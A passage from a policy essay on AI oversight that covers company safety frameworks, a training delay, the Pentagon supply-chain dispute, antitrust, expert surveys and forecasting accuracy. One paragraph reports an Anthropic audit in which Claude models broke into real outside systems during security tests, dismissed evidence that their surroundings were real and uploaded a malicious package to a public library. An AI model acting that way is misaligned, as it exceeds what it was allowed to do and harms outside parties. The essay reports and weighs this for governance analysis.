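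Outside testers have also found gaps in the way OpenAI monitors its own AI systems, and OpenAI then widened the monitoring.

Legal deadlines also seem to have had some effect. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Together with the weaker promises to pause, this suggests that companies respond to the rules by writing more without necessarily committing to more.

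In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examines four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The test instructions told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic concluded that the models had also behaved badly, because they dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide anything in these four cases.

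Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering judgement of its own product, and other developers can use the information to check their own tests. But Anthropic chose what to examine and what to publish, and readers can't confirm the reassuring claim about concealment without seeing the records. Because Anthropic did the audit itself, the arrangement was even less independent than the one in Gujarat, where factories chose their auditors.

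Developers also have less reason to be open than pilots, who usually escape a penalty for an honest mistake if they report it promptly. A developer that reports an incident may face a subpoena, bad publicity just before a share sale, and a lawsuit that uses its own blog posts as evidence. It may be right to punish a company that endangered the public, but companies will disclose less unless hiding an incident hurts them more than reporting it. SB 53 could help if legislators extended its reporting duty to near misses and set a heavy penalty for failing to report.

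### A six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller experiments would continue. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

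This is a rare case of a leading developer slowing down to its own disadvantage while its rivals carried on. However, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. The exact figure deserves little weight because it comes from a model, but a small effect makes sense, since Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and other developers may reach the dangerous capabilities first.

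The delay could still have benefits beyond the three days if better security prevents someone from stealing the next model or the alignment work finds a serious fault. It could also make it easier for another company to delay too. A forecast of when dangerous capabilities arrive would not include these benefits.

Competition seems to limit how much restraint a developer will show. In the same announcement, Anthropic says that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei's proposed law would make every leading developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The two rules don't cover exactly the same models, but on these figures Amodei would accept a wait four to six times as long if rivals had to accept it too.

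### When governments and courts make restraint costly

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, unlike in the earlier cases, the developer asked for more caution than the government did. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, Anthropic lost the contract, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

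Courts have disagreed about whether the government could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

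The Pentagon's concern is reasonable because an army can't depend on software that its supplier might change mid-war. Many people would also rather have elected governments than companies decide how the military uses a weapon. But a developer needs to be able to change a model after release to correct faults, and safety rules generally call for it to keep watching for them. If the ruling stands, developers that sell to the military will have a reason to give up control over their models. They may also conclude that publicly refusing a use will lose them a lot of money. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

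Competition law is another obstacle. It forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, because customers then pay more for worse products, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly closely resembles such an agreement. In September 2026, leaders of several developers publicly supported a slowdown. Chatbot subscribers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported that month.

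The suit may well fail, because saying in public that a slowdown would be good isn't the same as agreeing to one. It could still do harm by making companies' lawyers wary of talks between rivals, which are the most obvious way to build the trust that restraint depends on. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, November 2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

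Concern about exempting AI developers from competition law is reasonable, because companies could use an exemption to protect profits in the name of safety. A law that limits every developer's speed would avoid much of this problem, since companies wouldn't have to make agreements with each other. This is a reason to have a government set the pace, at least for developers within one country.

### Why nobody has a comparison group

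The effect of these rules is hard to judge because the main American developers all do business in California and Europe, so the same laws cover all of them and none can serve as a comparison. New York's law will cover them too. Some companies signed voluntary promises and others didn't, but they chose whether to sign, so the promises may not explain differences between the two groups. xAI never made the White House commitments and now has a failing grade, but that probably has more to do with xAI itself than with the effect of the commitments.

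Comparing developers' behavior before and after a law doesn't help much to isolate the law's effect either. In 2026 California's law took effect, the European Union began enforcement, AI agents broke into real companies, models became far more capable, and two leading developers prepared to sell shares. Any of these could have made a company more or less careful.

A comparison within each company would be better and would take little work. Stelling and colleagues could sort their 65 criteria into those that SB 53 requires companies to address and those it leaves out, then score the same frameworks again. If scores rose by 15 points on the required topics and 5 points on the others, the law probably accounted for about 10 points, because a general increase in concern about safety should raise both. With only 12 companies, the estimate would be rough, and it would measure companies' written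 policies rather than their conduct.

A single case can also disprove a general claim. OpenAI's board had full legal authority over the chief executive but couldn't enforce its decision, so legal authority isn't always enough. Four developers weakened their promises to pause when those promises might soon have mattered, which is a good reason not to rely on the next set of promises. Anthropic delayed a major training run while its rivals kept going, so voluntary delays are possible despite competition, although competition may keep them short.

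The cases can't show how often any of this happens, because a case becomes public only if someone discovers it or the company discloses it. Outsiders would probably never hear about a reviewer who quietly persuaded a developer to fix a model before release, or about a warning that managers ignored without any visible harm. Evaluators inside the companies could fill this gap by recording every time a safety rule delayed or changed a release, and every time someone overruled the rule. They could publish the totals each year without revealing company secrets.

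## What experts and the public expect from oversight

Until evaluators inside AI companies publish such records, surveys are another way to find out what people think would work. Researchers can ask whether a safety measure is desirable, whether anyone will adopt it, or how much danger it would remove. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others, but a measure that nearly every expert supports may never become law, or may achieve very little if it does.

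### What experts think developers should do

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), an influential early survey, asked only what companies trying to build AGI should do. In spring 2023, it invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and non-profits to rate their agreement with 50 statements, and 51 (55%) replied. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement, and 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit their models.

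The experts who didn't reply can't account for this, because even if all 41 of them opposed outside audits, about 54% of the 92 invited would still be in favour. The choice of whom to invite matters more. Schuett and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, chose organisations first, then people in them who knew a lot about AGI safety and governance. People who consider AGI a distraction are unlikely to work in that field, so the invitations probably missed most of them.

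Respondents also didn't have to weigh trade-offs, such as how long a delay they would accept for an audit or which practices they would give up in exchange for others. Many of the statements described what AI companies already did or planned to do, which may be why their employees agreed more strongly than academics did (1.54 versus 1.16, on a scale from −2 to 2).

The experts gave the least support to the measures that would require the most of competing developers: notifying other developers (0.4), avoiding sudden jumps in capability (0.6) and letting developers scrutinise each other (0.7). These measures are close to what the race models recommend and what American nuclear utilities do through INPO.

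Near-unanimous support for audits did not lead to them. Three years later, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessors still had access only to public information and products.

*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a mid-2024 survey designed to find disagreement. Its first round identified the questions about European AI governance that most divided 29 experts. Few of these experts came from industry, so the survey provides little evidence about where companies would resist.

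### How much danger experts think governance would remove

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of governance. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in its Delphi study, in which they answered anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and could then change their own. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, first if companies and governments carried on as they were, and then if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

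| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The experts therefore expected moderate efforts to remove roughly half of the danger. That is similar to the AI Futures Project's illustrative drop from 75% to around 40%, although the two sets of figures concern very different disasters. The estimate for competition fell the most, which fits the race models. That difference may not mean much, because the estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for competition under business as usual runs from 12% to 21.6%.

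These numbers are less alarming than they look because a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's yearly output. Each expert also rated only risks in their own field, and specialists may overrate the dangers they study.

The bigger problem is that Saeri and colleagues didn't tell the experts what the pragmatic efforts were. They kept the description short because they worried that details such as a share of GDP would anchor people's answers. They accept that one expert may have imagined voluntary tests while another imagined licences and inspectors, so the figures can't be used to support any particular law. Each expert also gave both estimates, and anyone who sees a scenario labelled "mitigations" next to one without them can guess which number should be lower. A better survey would give each expert one scenario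 at random, with a specific policy in it, and compare the groups.

The experts considered AI developers and governments most responsible for dealing with these risks, and users and the general public most vulnerable to them.

### Whether governments will act

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) in May and June 2026. The median forecast in each group was a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

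The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 came two days after the survey closed, but they didn't count because the company had already released the model. The 50% therefore applies only to a narrow kind of government interference with a model, and the chance of any kind was clearly higher.

The panel also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert gives this a 0.08% chance by 2030 and 1% by 2050. If it progresses rapidly, the figures are 1% and 5%. The institute varied the speed of AI progress but not the policy, so these estimates show how much experts fear fast progress but don't show how much they think a regulator would help. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything that large happened.

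| Question | What the survey asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it desirable? | Outside audits of AI models | 98% of experts agree |
| Will it happen? | A government restricts a model's first release | 50% chance by 2030 |
| How much would it help? | Unspecified "pragmatic" efforts | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities falls from 21.5% to 12% |

The answers can't be combined because each concerns a different measure. A survey that asked all three questions about the same measures would be more useful. Suppose audits have an 80% chance of adoption and would cut some risk by 1 percentage point, while a speed limit has a 15% chance and would cut it by 10 points. The speed limit then has the larger expected benefit (1.5 points against 0.8), even if fewer experts support it and it probably won't be adopted.

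### What the public wants, and whom it trusts

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll by a progressive research group, 66% wanted more and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and frequent AI users (62%) also wanted more. Stanford University's AI Index similarly found that worry about too little regulation outweighs worry about too much in all 50 states, according to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*.

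"Regulation" could mean many things, though, so someone who wants a law against deepfakes and someone who wants inspectors at OpenAI would both count towards the 66%. When Navigator Research asked people for their two main concerns, 44% chose safety and security, which covered risks as different as scams and threats to humanity. The economy was chosen by 35%, as were social effects such as fake content.

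Voters may not reward politicians for acting, either. Only 21% put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, compared with 61% for inflation. But that share has tripled since December 2025, and another large incident could raise it further.

People are much less sure who should regulate AI. A Pew Research Center poll of 5,119 American adults found that 67% don't trust the government to regulate AI and 59% don't trust companies to manage it, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). When Navigator let people choose up to three regulators, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency, 21% AI companies and 21% an international organisation. The support for independent experts is encouraging for Amodei's plan to put outside evaluators inside companies. But these experts can't fine a company or stop a release, so they would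 still need help from a government that most people don't trust to regulate AI.

Trust also varies between countries. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. In a 2026 Pew survey of seven middle-income countries, China came first with 43%, followed by the United States with 35% and the EU with 34%, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). These results suggest that an international body run on European lines wouldn't seem neutral everywhere, though they don't show that opinion has reversed, because the two surveys covered different countries.

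Answers like these partly reflect how much people like a government. In Poland, 61% of those with a favourable view of the EU trusted it on AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view, though few people in either group are likely to have studied the AI Act.

Only 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI effectively, so a president who signed a treaty like the one in "AI 2040: Plan A" would have to persuade voters that inspectors could catch China cheating. The equipment needed to detect cheating doesn't exist yet.

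### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI developers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to SmarterX, an AI education company. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it was published, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. The signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg.

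The letter's signatories are asking for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This is a more modest request than many descriptions of the letter suggest. Both people who oppose a slowdown today and people who wanted one years ago could sign it.

The signers volunteered, so the letter can't show what share of AI employees agree with it. It's also unclear which employees to count, because Google alone employs well over 100,000 people, most of whom don't build frontier models. Employees may also have found it easier to sign once their bosses had signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter.

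It is still useful evidence against the narrower claim, sometimes made by critics, that only outsiders who don't understand the technology want governments involved. More than a thousand people who build it publicly asked a government for help, and many of them could lose money if their company slowed down.

### The same small circle

Many of the people who answer expert surveys also write the research that supports oversight. Stephen Cave, who warned in 2018 about talk of an AI race, took part in the Delphi study. His co-author Ó hÉigeartaigh helped write the study, as did Han, who built the evolutionary model of when regulation helps. Many of the study's authors also served as experts in it. When the models and the surveys agree, this may partly reflect the views of the same people.

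The experts may still be right, just as engineers who study bridges are right that bridges need inspecting. A survey could test how much the choice of experts affects the results by adding experts on regulation who have never worked on AI, such as people who have run aviation or drug agencies. Although they know less about AI models, they know more about how rules fail.

### How good the forecasters are

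Experts' estimates would deserve more weight if their earlier forecasts had been accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and concludes that nearly everyone underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

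Some forecasts of AI progress were far too slow. In December 2024 the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI wouldn't solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

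Other forecasts were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. Forecasters still seem to underestimate progress in general, because most of the large misses were underestimates.

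The likelihood of rapid progress affects how people should interpret the risk estimates. Suppose a reader accepts the panel's figures for a catastrophe by 2050, 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress, and for simplicity considers only those two cases. If the reader thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, the overall risk is 2%. If Todd's evidence raises that chance to 75%, the overall risk rises to 4%, even though the reader's estimate of the danger in each case hasn't changed.

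Better forecasts of AI capabilities wouldn't necessarily lead to better forecasts of a policy's effects. Researchers give AI models the same tests every few months, so forecasters can extend a trend and soon find out whether they were wrong. An inspection law has no such trend, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Forecasters can also be right about effects while being wrong about capabilities. Todd notes that most correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP by now, even though they badly underestimated the technology.

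The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 169 people on 38 questions from 2022 about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, so their records give no reason to prefer one group's view of the longer-term dangers.

AI forecasters have a similar weakness. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones. Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead, as in the earlier example of the inspection law that seemed to cause accidents.

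The institute's researchers are trying to measure this with Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to see what the decision caused, then check whether an AI forecaster predicted it. This is a clever way to compare forecasters, but the game's rules stay fixed, so it doesn't capture how companies look for ways around a new law.

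A randomised trial of how AI auditors are paid, like the one suggested earlier, could provide a more realistic test. Experts could first predict how many more hidden faults the centrally paid teams would report. A few such trials would show which experts, if any, are good at predicting what oversight does.
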